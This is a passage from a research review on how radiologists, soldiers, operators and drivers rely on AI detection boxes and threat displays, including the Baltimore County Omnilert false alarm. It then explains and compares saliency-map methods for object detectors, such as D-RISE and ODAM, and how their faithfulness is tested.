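| Aneurysms found with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Falsely marked arteries rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| The same arteries with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |

The least experienced radiologists recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 falsely marked arteries with AI, compared with 9 without it. More experienced radiologists did not change their recommendations significantly. Each group had only three radiologists, so individual differences could easily distort the comparison. The researchers also selected scans on which the AI had marked something, so the study was better suited to testing false marks than missed aneurysms.

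The researchers had encouraged trust by first showing everyone five examples with correct marks and then telling them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. But some of the reliance they observed may not reflect trust. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), one of the studies that Sánchez appraises. A supposed AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing how suspicious a mammogram looks. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the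 experiment didn't measure how often the radiologists would have been right without one. The advice was also about the whole mammogram, so it didn't direct attention to a particular place as a box does. In a separate experiment in Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

How a doctor uses the AI may matter as much as experience. In Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray study, one of the three radiologists followed the boxes almost every time. This radiologist found 99% of the lumps the AI had marked correctly, but only 2 of 12 on images where the AI had missed the lump and drawn no box. When reading without the AI's help, the same radiologist found 8 of those 12. The other two each found slightly more of the 12 with the AI's help than without it.

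The radiologist who followed the boxes had an overall sensitivity of 79% without them and 81% with them, while overall specificity rose from 63% to 82%. The simulated AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, so the radiologist's results had come to match the AI's.

Marks can also make doctors more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they changed their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

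Doctors also defer to one another, sometimes more than they defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who saw an AI's opinion first with those who saw a human colleague's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI had lower specificity at the chosen threshold. Doctors can evidently challenge an AI in some settings, and a fair test of over-reliance should account for how they respond to human mistakes.

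### Boxes compared with example images

A randomised experiment published in 2024 compared boxes with another way of explaining an AI's diagnosis. It involved 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with a diagnosis from a simulated AI. The AI's advice was correct for six randomly chosen cases and incorrect for the other two. Each diagnosis came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%.

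One group of physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray, with text saying that the AI had found the two images similar. Both groups could accept, edit or reject the advice.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
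| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time spent on incorrect advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the small difference between the groups was not significant, but each physician saw only two wrong AI diagnoses, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Across all cases, physicians with boxes were right 76% of the time and those with example images 71%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so physicians with boxes did about as well as they would have by accepting its diagnosis every time.

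Boxes may have helped partly by showing physicians where to look. An example image can show what a broken rib looks like, but not which of the patient's ribs is broken. When the AI correctly diagnosed a broken rib, 64% of physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example image. For pneumonia in the upper right lung, about 95% of each group was right.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", or "reliance without verification". Each score was the agreement between a physician's final diagnosis and the AI's, divided by the time the physician spent on the advice. Quick agreement gave a high positive score, quick disagreement gave a strongly negative one, and a slow decision either way gave a score near zero. Scores were higher with boxes whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that boxes may reduce under-reliance on good advice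 but increase over-reliance on bad advice.

The measure is better evidence that physicians were fast than that they failed to check the advice. Looking inside a box may take less time than comparing two X-rays, and a physician who inspected the box and agreed after five seconds would score the same as one who agreed after five seconds without inspecting it. The low accuracy with wrong advice is stronger evidence of over-reliance. Physicians were right on most cases when the advice was correct but on only about a quarter when it was incorrect, and random assignment makes it unlikely that harder images explain such a large gap.

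The benefit of boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. With correct advice, boxes worked better than example images for non-radiologists only when the AI's confidence was high, and for radiologists only when it was low. But the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical example images when confidence was high, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the confidence score from the effect of the boxes or example images shown with it.

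Every physician saw either boxes or an example image, and none received the diagnosis alone. The boxes may therefore have made physicians more accurate than a diagnosis alone would have, or the example images may have distracted them and made them less accurate. Three radiologists designed the boxes to look like a very good AI's output, so a real detector's boxes might be less helpful. Physicians rated the AI's advice about equally useful with either display, even though their own accuracy differed.

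## How do these displays perform in target recognition, weapon alerts and automated driving?

Soldiers, guards and drivers may have to act within seconds, whereas a radiologist who doubts a box can look again, ask a colleague or order another scan. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, estimate that someone defending a site may have only a few tens of seconds to detect a drone, identify it, alert the right people and respond. The situation also keeps changing. A drone can look like a bird or fly behind a building, and its mark on the screen may be out of date if the sensors have lost it.

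People in these jobs may also get little feedback. A guard who wrongly dismisses an alert may never learn of the mistake unless someone fires the gun. The people harmed by a mistake, such as a civilian whom a soldier takes for an enemy, often never see the display.

### Telling operators about false alarms

Navies search for mines with sonar, and some use software that draws boxes around suspicious shapes on the seabed. Developers usually set this software to miss few mines, so it raises many false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling operators how many false alarms to expect helps them. The 70 participants came from a Canadian university and had no experience of the job. They searched sonar images, half of which contained an artificial mine, using a simulated detector at two settings.

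| | Lower false-alarm setting | Higher false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Mines missed out of 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Share of boxes that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Images the detector judged correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Images participants judged correctly | 81% | 82% |

The boxes did not clearly help. Without them, participants were right 70% of the time in their first block of images and 84% in a later one, so with some practice they did as well alone as with the detector. Their sensitivity (d′) was significantly lower when the detector was set to its higher false-alarm rate than in that later unaided block. Someone who combined their own judgment with the detector's output perfectly could have been right about 90% of the time, if their errors had been independent of the detector's.

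Half of the participants learned the detector's false-alarm rate before each block with boxes. They trusted the detector more than the others did but were no better at finding mines. When the detector drew more boxes, uninformed participants reported mines slightly more readily. Informed participants hardly changed, which was reasonable because mines were equally common at both settings.

However, the instructions gave the false alarm rates as 12% and 24% of trials, when these were the rates for images without a mine. False alarms occurred on 6% and 12% of all images, so participants who took the instructions literally expected twice as many as they got.

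When targets are rare, the false-alarm rate is also a poor guide to how likely a box is to be right. If only 1 sonar image in 100 held a mine, about 6% of the boxes would be right at the lower setting and 4% at the higher one. Knocton and colleagues suggest giving operators this percentage instead of the false-alarm rate in future studies.

Information about reliability had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their simulated aid checked whether a target carried a working friendly transponder, rather than analysing images. If it found none, it answered "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with faulty equipment. Of the 24 participants, those who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than those who did not. The results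 may differ because Wang, Jamieson and Hollands varied how often the aid was right, which gave people a reason to rely on it more or less, while Knocton and colleagues kept overall accuracy constant and changed only the mix of errors.

### Threat estimates for soldiers

Future headsets might show soldiers a box around a person and an estimate of whether that person is an enemy. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this in virtual reality with 36 US soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. A figure in uniform walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to classify it as friendly or enemy by its camouflage. Some figures wore a blend of the two patterns, which made them harder to classify. Soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

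Every figure had a box around it. In some blocks, the soldiers also saw a threat estimate above the box, from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy). One version showed the estimate as a bar and the other as up to ten filled dots, so an estimate of 75 appeared as a bar three-quarters full or as eight dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

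Neither version clearly changed the overall error rate. The important difference was in figures with unblended camouflage that started far away.

| Unblended camouflage | Box alone | Box and bar | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enemy" answers that were wrong, near start | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| "Enemy" answers that were wrong, far start | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| "Friendly" answers that were wrong, far start | 38% | 39% | 37% |

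With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy and were usually right when they did. With threat estimates, they lost this caution for distant figures. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the display when the target was hard to see. But this reliance seems to have been harmful, because more of the figures they called enemies were friendly, while their "friendly" answers became no more accurate.

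The size of the increase is uncertain. The 95% intervals for wrong "enemy" answers at the far start were 6–34% with the box alone and 20–47% with dots. The interval printed for the bar is probably a misprint, because it doesn't contain its own estimate. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers under each display but did not report a direct test between displays. Soldiers took only 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so they may have acted on early, less accurate estimates. A programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second, so the researchers could not analyse response times.

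A designer could reduce this risk by withholding the estimate until it is reasonably accurate, but the soldier would then have less time to use it. Some other augmented-reality designs change the highlight itself, for example by softening it, instead of adding a number or gauge.

### When military personnel resist AI advice

Soldiers do not always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets answered, saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They conveyed confidence by describing the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, rather than by giving a score for each image.

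When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with an estimated 18% for a group of 702 young people with university experience from the general public in nine countries. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often under both descriptions.

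Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, barely better than guessing between two answers. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the effect of such a large difference in ability is hard to remove completely.

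The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of cases, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. It is a share of 516 cases, which is close to the expected number of all easier images with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 images × 4/9, or about 524).

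*Black Box Warfare* (2026) studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real AI target-selection system and decided whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

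The study's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the added information as "explainable AI" features that led to more thoughtful evaluations. According to a reader's comment under the post, this information consisted of three pieces of source data for each strike. Unlike a heat map, which gives evidence only about the model, an intelligence source gives an officer evidence about the target.

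Explanations that lead officers to approve more AI-recommended strikes improve decisions only if the additional strikes are justified. Officers could therefore follow AI advice as readily as human advice and still not rely on it appropriately.

### The weapon alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system called Omnilert flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. They handcuffed and searched him. The Banner, a local news outlet, reports that they found only an empty crisp packet. Omnilert searches images from thousands of school cameras and sends alerts to staff.

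People reviewed the image twice before anyone called the police. Omnilert's monitoring team thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the image to the school district. The company said the object still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it was not one. Police showed the image to the student, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. The company did not release the image, citing its privacy policy.

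The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that the second review quickly reached the right decision.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department safety facilitator review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
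| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The process broke down after the alert was cancelled. The principal had received the alert for information only, since the district's safety staff were responsible for deciding whether to call the police. The Banner reports that Maryland's education inspector general later found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image on a phone. The inspector general noted that zooming in could lead someone to overlook the separate text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

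A more accurate detector would have prevented this alert, but any detector will sometimes be wrong, and better handling of cancellations would help with other false alarms too. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing that number and having staff use the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, also uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to security staff. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also recommended training twice a year for school executives and police, and the district accepted the recommendations.

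Explanations for the false alarm still differed after the investigation. The company blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way the student held it. The inspector general concluded that the system had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, and found no sign of racial bias. The student's grandfather still believed that race had played a part. An explanation of what triggered the alert might help settle such disputes, but the reviewers who cancelled the alert did not need one because they could see that there was no gun.

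The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the rest may have involved toy guns or other lookalikes rather than detector errors. Either way, staff who see so many harmless alerts could start to dismiss real ones, as the airport screeners did with correct frames. In this case, someone instead acted on an alert that the reviewers had already dismissed.

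### What the car has detected

Automated cars can show their occupants which pedestrians, vehicles and other objects they have detected. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) studied a display that colours each pixel by the kind of object it belongs to (semantic segmentation). They ran two online experiments. The first used a simulated drive and had 32 participants. The second had 41 participants and used a video of a real drive, coloured by a real segmentation network. Showing the colours as an augmented-reality overlay on the scene improved people's grasp of what was happening around the car (situation awareness) while keeping mental effort low.

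A display like this could reveal a missed object more easily than a box on an X-ray can. An occupant who sees a cyclist ahead with no colour over them can tell that the car may have missed the cyclist. But the occupant must be looking at the right place in time to act, and the display must show the same detections the car uses to drive. If the software hides low-scoring detections from the screen, the car might still brake for a cyclist who appears unmarked.

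Measures of trust, situation awareness and mental effort do not show whether people can foresee the car's mistakes. An occupant might trust the car more because the overlay looks impressive, or trust it less after noticing a harmless error. Researchers could test foresight directly by stopping the video before the car reacts, asking participants whether the car has recognised a cyclist, and comparing their answers with the detector's output. Some experiments with explanations of driving detectors use a similar method.

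As with reliance, the overall share of correct answers can hide the errors that matter. If a car detects the cyclist in 95 of 100 clips, someone who always answers that the car has detected the cyclist is right 95% of the time but predicts none of the 5 misses. The important figures for safety are how many of the 5 misses people predict and how often they predict a miss when the car has detected the cyclist. A driver who must be ready to take over also needs to predict the miss early enough to steer or brake.

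### Little evidence from real operations

Secrecy makes it hard to find out how these displays perform in use. Knocton and colleagues note that the settings of operational mine detectors are not public. Doroftei and colleagues base their advice partly on trials of real counter-drone systems. They report a measurable effect from putting the evidence for an alert in one place and letting operators point a camera with one action. But they withhold details of individual systems to protect participants' confidentiality, so readers can't compare the displays.

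Accounts of AI in war are even harder to check. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a passage of *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports that many Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system for identifying suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect. An experiment in which officers hesitate to follow AI cannot resolve this disagreement, because the pressure and orders in a real campaign may be very different.

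Schools may not provide much more public data. A Maryland law (Maryland General Assembly, 2025) requires a study of weapon detection in schools, including AI software, but keeps the information collected for the study out of the public record. MCSS (2025), the state agency conducting the two-year study, says that its published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems.

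Researchers could learn a great deal from anonymised logs that recorded what each operator saw, what they did, how long they took and whether the alert was right. The logs would miss weapons that neither the detector nor the operator noticed. Finding those would require an independent check, such as the covert tests with imitation weapons that airports already use.

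## How is a saliency map for an object detector made, and does it show what the detector used?

An engineer trying to prevent another false alarm like the one in Baltimore County would need to know what triggered it. A saliency map could help, but only if it is faithful, meaning that the areas it marks are the ones that affected the detector's output.

### One map for each box

A classifier gives each class one score for the whole image, so Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining classifiers, marks everything in the image that raised the score for a class. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to the detector YOLOv3, it marked all the objects of similar kinds instead of just the one in the chosen box. A map like this is little help to an operator who asks why one particular person has a box labeled "gun", because it highlights everyone in the scene.

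Detectors also predict a position for each box, and a map of the class score does not explain that position. If researchers hide part of the image to see what changes, the detector produces a new set of candidate boxes, which may not include an exact match for the original. They then need a rule for deciding whether one of the new boxes counts as the same detection.

### D-RISE: hiding parts of the image

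Petsiuk and colleagues' method, D-RISE, supplies such a rule. It needs only the images that go into a detector and the candidates that come out, so it can work even if the manufacturer keeps the network secret. It has five steps:

1. Choose the box to explain (the target).
2. Create thousands of random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of leaving the image visible. The software enlarges the grid to cover the image, softens the edges and shifts it by a random amount.
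3. Run the detector on the image under each mask.
4. Score how well each new candidate matches the target, and use the best score as the weight of that mask.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add the results together.

The match between the target t and a candidate j is

match(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × (Pₜ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖) × Oⱼ.

The first factor is the overlap of the two boxes. The second is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 if the probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. The third is the candidate's objectness, which the formula omits for detectors that do not provide it. Because the formula multiplies the three, one low value makes the match poor. For example, a well-placed box labelled "umbrella" is a poor match for a knife.

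The table below shows an invented example with four masks. The suitcase has four parts: a knife's blade, the knife's handle, an umbrella and a pair of shoes. Each mask leaves two parts visible.

| Visible parts | Overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Weight of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade and handle | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Blade and umbrella | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Handle and shoes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
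| Umbrella and shoes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Each part's value on the map is the sum of the weights of the masks that left it visible. The blade gets 0.81 + 0.43 = 1.24, the handle 0.81 + 0.10 = 0.91, the umbrella 0.43 + 0.01 = 0.44 and the shoes 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, so the map is brightest on the blade.

The umbrella happened to be visible together with the blade, so it scores four times as high as the shoes, even if neither affected the detector. Using thousands of masks evens out most such coincidences, but some remain as speckles in the background. Finer grids produce more speckles unless the number of masks also rises. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 survey of explanation methods for detectors, describes the finished map as a clear indication of the regions the model relied on, which is too strong a claim for a noisy estimate.

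D-RISE is also slow. With 5,000 masks and a powerful graphics card, it took about 70 seconds to map all the detections in an image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which is too long for a screener to wait for every bag.

### ODAM: using the network's gradients

A faster approach uses values from inside the network. As a detector processes an image, it produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers for how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. Software can calculate the gradient of any output, such as the score of one box, with respect to each value in these grids. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that value changed slightly.

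Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each grid, which gives every pattern a single weight and discards the information about location. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, kept a separate weight for each location instead. Their map for an output Y is

H = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ ).

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map, ∂Y/∂Aₖ is its grid of gradients, Φ smooths that grid, and ∘ multiplies two grids location by location. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

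Suppose a pattern has a value of 2 on each of two people, and these are the only two locations. The gradient of the left person's score is 0.6 on the left person and 0 on the right person. Grad-CAM would average the gradients to 0.3 and give both people a heat of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Without smoothing, ODAM would give the left person a heat of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right person 0.

Zhao and Chan report that ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, compared with about three minutes per image for D-RISE with the same detector. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, later tested both methods on five newer detectors and measured 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object for ODAM and 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE, even with only 2,000 masks. In both comparisons, only ODAM was fast enough for live use. Its main drawback is that it needs access to the network's internal values, which a customer might not have.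 It also relies on gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes and may not predict the effect of a large one, such as hiding a knife's whole handle.

ODAM can produce separate maps for the class score and for each edge of the box. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class maps were brightest near the middle of the object, while the edge maps were brightest around its outer parts. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that does the same with four other gradient methods, giving five maps for every detection. In tests on three detectors, no method was best at explaining both the class and the box for all three.

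### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Nobody has a list of the pixels a detector really used, so researchers test maps indirectly. Three checks are common:

- **Deletion** removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and tracks how quickly the detection weakens. A faster fall gives a lower and better score.
- **Insertion** starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. A faster rise gives a higher and better score.
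- **The pointing game** counts how often the brightest point of the map lies on the object, or within the box that people have drawn around it.

Deletion and insertion test a map's faithfulness because they measure changes in the detector's output. If removing the tenth of an image that the map marks brightest cuts the score for "knife" from 0.9 to 0.2, the map probably marked something that affected the score.

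Deleting irrelevant pixels could also lower the score, because a grey patch in the middle of a suitcase is unlike anything in the detector's training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the score of the predicted class or the correct one. Zhao and Chan replaced deleted pixels with random values, while Petsiuk and colleagues used plain grey, so their deletion scores are not comparable. D-RISE has a similar weakness, because its masks also create images unlike those the detector was trained on.

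Most of these tests cover only correct detections. Xiang and colleagues used objects the detector had labelled correctly, with a score and an IoU above 0.5, and Zhao and Chan required an IoU above 0.9. Good results on such detections are weak evidence about the maps for wrong ones, such as an umbrella rib marked as a knife, where an explanation would be most useful.

### Why a map on the object may still be wrong

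The pointing game measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A program that drew a bright spot in the centre of every correct box would score almost perfectly without using any information about how the detector worked. A faithful map could score poorly. For example, if a detector recognised skis by the poles beside them, a faithful map would be bright on the poles rather than the skis.

In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, different methods did better on the two kinds of check. One method, Visual Precision Search (VPS), divides the image into patches and ranks them by their effect on the detection. For the detector Deformable DETR, VPS did better than ODAM on both deletion (0.314 against 0.332, where lower is better) and insertion (0.310 against 0.273, where higher is better). But the brightest point on the VPS map was inside the object's box only 33% of the time, compared with 75%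 for ODAM, so someone choosing by eye would probably have preferred ODAM.

The deletion and insertion scores may overstate how good VPS is, because they measure something very close to what it was designed to do. In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed VPS to pick patches that preserve the detection when only those patches are visible and destroy it when they are missing.

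Developers can also train a detector so that its maps look better. Zhao and Chan trained one to produce similar maps for boxes on the same object and different maps for boxes on different objects. The share of the map's total brightness inside the correct box rose from 73% to 80%, but the deletion and insertion scores both got slightly worse. Zhao and Chan describe this as a trade-off, because a map confined to one object leaves out any context the detector used. The title of a 2026 paper, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warns against assuming that a map that falls more squarely on the object is a more accurate account of what the detector used.

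Some researchers want the map to come from the detector's own calculations. *PIEDet* (2026) argues that methods applied after the detector has finished are separate from its decision process, so their faithfulness is hard to guarantee. Xiang and colleagues' method, EIVE, uses attention weights, which control how much the network uses each part of the image when it produces a box. EIVE took less than a tenth of a second per object on ordinary photographs and had the best insertion score for most of the detectors.

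With Deformable DETR, EIVE's brightest point was inside the correct box 99.6% of the time. This may be partly because Deformable DETR takes its information from points near its current estimate of the object's position. Attention weights are also not guaranteed to show what a model used, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that in classifiers these weights often do not.

### Maps that survive the loss of the model

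A saliency map that explains a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomising the weights layer by layer from the output backwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

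Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. A map that sharply outlines a knife can therefore look like a convincing explanation but contain almost no information about the detector.

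Two other methods gave more confusing results. Integrated Gradients maps, for example, still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A person looking at the map might easily miss this change, even though a computer could detect it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some of these failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. If an image contains one obvious object, maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld built new tasks to separate the two explanations, some using images with several objects. Guided Backpropagation passed the revised test.

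For object detectors, the outcome of a sanity check seems to depend more on the network than on the saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three detectors and applied Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each.

| Detector | What happened to the maps when the weights were random |
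|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | They mostly turned into noise, as they should |
| SSD | They still traced outlines in the image |
| Faster R-CNN | With Guided Backpropagation, they showed a checkerboard pattern |

The team judged the maps partly by eye and used only 15 images. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the random-weight and the shuffled-label tests, but they ran the shuffled-label test only on a version of SSD, which passed. *DExT*, an earlier paper by the same team, used deletion and insertion and found SSD to be the best explained of the three detectors. A developer who wanted the most explainable detector would therefore have chosen EfficientDet-D0 based on the first paper's tests and SSD based on deletion and insertion.

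Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible when they randomised the detector's weights. This is unsurprising, since a random network rarely produces a box that matches the target. The result shows that the maps depend on the model, but not that they mark the areas the detector used.

### Different methods, different winners

Zhao and Chan found ODAM better than D-RISE, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse. Both teams used photographs from COCO, but Zhao and Chan tested a conventional detector, FCOS, while Chen and colleagues tested a text-guided one, Grounding DINO. The deletion and insertion scores use different scales, so they can be compared only within each detector.

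| | FCOS: D-RISE | FCOS: ODAM | Grounding DINO: D-RISE | Grounding DINO: ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 43.4 | 50.3 | 0.441 | 0.310 |
| Brightest point in the box | 83% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that ODAM does worse on Grounding DINO because the network mixes text with the image, so the gradients reflect both. The type of image matters too. Xiang and colleagues tested the two methods on the detector DETR and found almost identical insertion scores on COCO, but D-RISE scored clearly higher on photographs taken in poor light.

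D-RISE did worst on a collection of crowded scenes in which every object is a person. The brightest point of its map was in the correct box only 1.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. Zhao and Chan explain that class similarity carries little information when there are few classes. If a mask hides the target person, a box on the person next to them may still count as a good match. A weapon detector with a single class could have the same problem where several marked objects overlap.

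An operator who compared two maps of the same detection could therefore see two different explanations and have no way to tell which was more accurate. A method's good average score on one detector does not show that its maps will be accurate for another.

### Poor localisation on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. The maps came from classifiers trained on whole-image labels, so the evidence about detectors is indirect. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding, such as collapsed lungs and implanted devices, as the reference. A separate group of radiologists then marked the same images to show how closely experts could be expected to agree.

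Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its brightest point fell on the finding 29% less often than the point chosen by the second group of radiologists. Its overlap with the reference outlines was 27% lower than theirs. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and the maps did worse on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. But Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

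Saliency maps could be poorly localised even when the classifier was accurate. For devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the classifier had an area under the curve of 0.97, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the saliency method or the model was at fault. The method may have marked the wrong place, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier was using something else in the image. A doctor who saw a misplaced map would also find it hard to tell which had happened.

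Detectors learn from boxes drawn around objects, so they should be more likely than these classifiers to use the object itself. But small and irregular objects are common in luggage too, and a coarse map of a thin blade could easily highlight whatever lies next to it as well.

### Manipulated maps

Researchers have also changed saliency maps deliberately. Adebayo and colleagues cite two teams that manipulated the maps of image classifiers, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two more that found that maps are sensitive to image changes too small for people to see. In such attacks, the model's answer can stay the same while the map highlights a different part of the image.

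Someone who could alter the images sent to a detector might use this to make a detection look better supported than it was, or to draw a reviewer's attention to a harmless area. This would be harder at a checkpoint, where an attacker controls the contents of the bag but not the pixels of the X-ray. The experiments show that a map cannot serve as independent proof that a detection is sound, but they used classifiers, so they do not show how easily an attacker could do the same with D-RISE or ODAM.

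### Finding context outside the box

One argument for saliency maps is that they have helped to explain some errors. The ski poles and the tap, described earlier, are two cases of detectors using things outside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues discovered the tap's role when they averaged the maps of many sinks and noticed a bright area above them. They realised only then that the people who labelled the images had not counted the tap as part of the sink. In another image, the map suggested that the detector had labelled a television as a microwave because of what surrounded it.

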